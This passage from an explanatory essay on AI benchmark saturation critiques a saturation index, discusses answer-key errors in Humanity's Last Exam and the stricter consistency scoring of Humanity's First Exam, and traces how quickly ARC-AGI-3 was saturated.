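Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. A smaller effective size may also allow for some noise that the ordinary formula ignores, such as differences in prompts, but the square root is a compromise and not an estimate of that noise. The next table repeats the calculation with the full test size for the five benchmarks whose figures the paper gives in detail.

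| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index as published | Index with full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
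| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Each version of the index misclassifies some benchmarks. The published version rates LiveCodeBench as highly saturated, although the first and fifth models are 3.9 points apart on 1,000 items. That gap is almost three ordinary standard errors, enough to distinguish the two models. The version that uses the full test size rates MATH-500 as having low saturation, although only five questions separate its top five models, a difference that sampling error could explain.

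The five benchmarks rank in the same order in both versions of the index, and the order of all 60 holds fairly well, with the paper reporting a rank correlation of 0.92. However, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are, but poor for counting how many are saturated.

The paper's main result is that 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation by the published index, including 14 with very high saturation. The count would be quite different with another effective test size, but it is still good evidence that scores bunch together at the top of many benchmarks outside NLI.

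The index also leaves out half of the paper's definition, the requirement that top scores be near the ceiling. The team had no independent estimate of each ceiling and used the best score so far, which puts the top model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its best score was about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation, so some of the 29 may be benchmarks on which models are stuck for now.

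### Age, size and secrecy

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Among those released in the previous two years, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose with age from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the team analysed all the properties together. Benchmarks with more citations were also more saturated, but mainly because they were older.

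The other consistent predictor was a small test set. This is partly because the formula for the index includes the number of test items. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 85%, the index is 0.89 for a test of 100 items and 0.32 for one of 10,000. Small tests do separate models less well, as the 146 items of WNLI showed, but the index would rate them as more saturated even if test size had no effect on models' scores.

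Akhtar and colleagues also tested several features that might protect a benchmark:

- Hidden test answers showed no benefit, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for such benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The abstract's statement that public test data makes no difference is too strong for four cases.
- Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. These groups had 31 and 28 members and similar ages, so this comparison is more reliable.
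- Benchmarks in several languages looked less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average.
- Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Crowdsourced ones were more saturated, but also older.

The result for experts fits the experience with crowdworkers in NLI. It is a correlation, though, and experts may also simply choose harder subjects.

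The paper also recommends adversarial collection and regular updates, but its support for them is qualitative. Its example of adversarial collection, Dynabench, is not among the 60 benchmarks. The two regularly updated benchmarks in the table above, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, both have a high index. Updates can keep test items out of training data without making the items harder.

The 60 benchmarks include ANLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, but SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE are not listed separately. The five best ANLI averages in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's November 2026 tests range from 61.6% to 77.9%. Applying the formula to these scores, with 3,200 items, gives an index of about 0.03. ANLI still separated those models easily, although the tests did not include the strongest models of 2026.

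Song and Park (2026) argue in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* that the leaderboard-based index of Akhtar and colleagues cannot explain why scores bunch together, and they propose examining the items instead. One of their tests removes the question and leaves only the answer options, much as a hypothesis-only model is given no premise. Another replaces the wrong options with names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still get the item wrong, a person checks whether the answer key is wrong.

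### Expert questions that models fail

ANLI's creators kept examples that a current model got wrong, and several recent benchmarks use the same rule. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied it to expert knowledge. Almost 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote questions in over a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

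Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. Exact-answer questions went forward only if the models failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose 2,500 for the public set.

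Scores at launch ran from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say the low scores were "partially by design". BERT scored zero on the first round of ANLI for the same reason. The launch scores were above zero because a model can fail a question once and get it right on another try.

The paper also described a score of 50% as plausible by the end of 2025. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page with 55.5%, and Claude Opus 5 ranked second with 54.9%. The 0.6-point gap is well within sampling error, even on all 2,500 questions. Newer models have since replaced both.

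Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. These were text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ in other subjects. If it held for the whole exam, a model that was always right would score about 84%.

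Screening out questions that models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 970. The screen keeps the 194 good questions that models fail and all 30 faulty ones, since a correct answer to a faulty question counts as a failure. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 13%. ANLI had the same problem in its later rounds, but its verifiers could check a sentence about melee weapons in a few seconds, whereas few people can check the answer to a research-level physics question.

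### Easy questions that models fail

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark published in November, used a similar screen to find easy questions. In one, a picture shows several coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The paper cites ANLI and Dynabench as forerunners. Its questions went through these steps:

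1. The team wrote a question and put it to five models, four times each. They kept it only if at least one answer was wrong.
2. They wrote four variants of each question, for example with other names or a different layout. Each variant had to cause at least one error among seven models.
3. Four people answered the original question without tools. The team kept it if at least three were right, which left 251 of 315 questions.
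4. Reviewers looked for ambiguities and wrong answers and removed another 115 questions with all their variants. The team then dropped one variant of each remaining question.

The result is 136 groups of four questions, or 544 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.8% of them correctly on a single try, and the five highest scores are within 1.7 points of each other. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives a saturation index of about 0.89, so by that measure the benchmark was close to very high saturation when it came out.

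Kelly and colleagues therefore use a stricter score, the probability that a model gives 16 right answers in a row, four to each question in a group. They estimate it from six tries per question. If c of the six are right, the probability that four tries drawn from them are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

and the score for the group is the product over its four questions. A model that answers three questions correctly every time and misses the fourth once in six tries gets C(5, 4)/C(6, 4), or 5/15. One mistake in 24 answers thus reduces the group's score from 100% to 33%.

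| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

On the stricter score, the gap between first and fifth place grows to 11.9 points and the index falls to about 0.48. Changing the scoring rule for the same questions can therefore make a benchmark informative again, at least for a while. It also changes what the benchmark measures, from whether a model can solve a problem to whether it does so every time. That consistency may well matter more for a program that handles thousands of requests unsupervised.

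The comparison with humans is weaker. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that survived the screen, and 12 of the 18 models beat that figure on the full set. Even the human figure is inflated, because the team kept only questions that most of its raters had solved. Nobody measured how often people answer correctly 16 times in a row. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would do so only about 21% of the time. The questions are easy in that most people can solve them, but there is no evidence that people answer them more reliably than the best models.

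The choice of screening models may also have affected the ranking, as it did when Phang and colleagues filtered MultiNLI with 18 models. Kelly and colleagues tested mostly newer models, 16 of which came out after they had finished collecting questions, so most models were not tested on questions chosen for their own mistakes. But newer models from a company may share weaknesses with its older ones. The seven screening models included three from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, and OpenAI's models took four of the top six places. OpenAI's models may be better at these questions, but that would have been easier to judge if the screen had used equal numbers of models from each company.

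Models from different companies share some weaknesses. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers now come from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects that partly overlap. Models almost always got logical deduction questions right, although people found them among the hardest.

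### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a benchmark can now go from nearly impossible for models to solved. It consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player must discover. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 99.9% and "saturates" the test. In November, the later GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model with a verified score of 100%.

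GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The difference of almost 30 points came from how the test presented the environments to the model and handled its replies. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on the standard setup, at 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Both models still fail at least a fifth of the benchmark on that setup, although the adapted one leaves no room for improvement.

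Models took 14 months to pass the human baseline on GLUE and 20 months on SuperGLUE, starting within 20 points of the baseline on both. On ARC-AGI-3, their scores rose through almost the whole scale in eight months. Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer, perhaps because it depends on recall of specialist facts and because some of its official answers are wrong.
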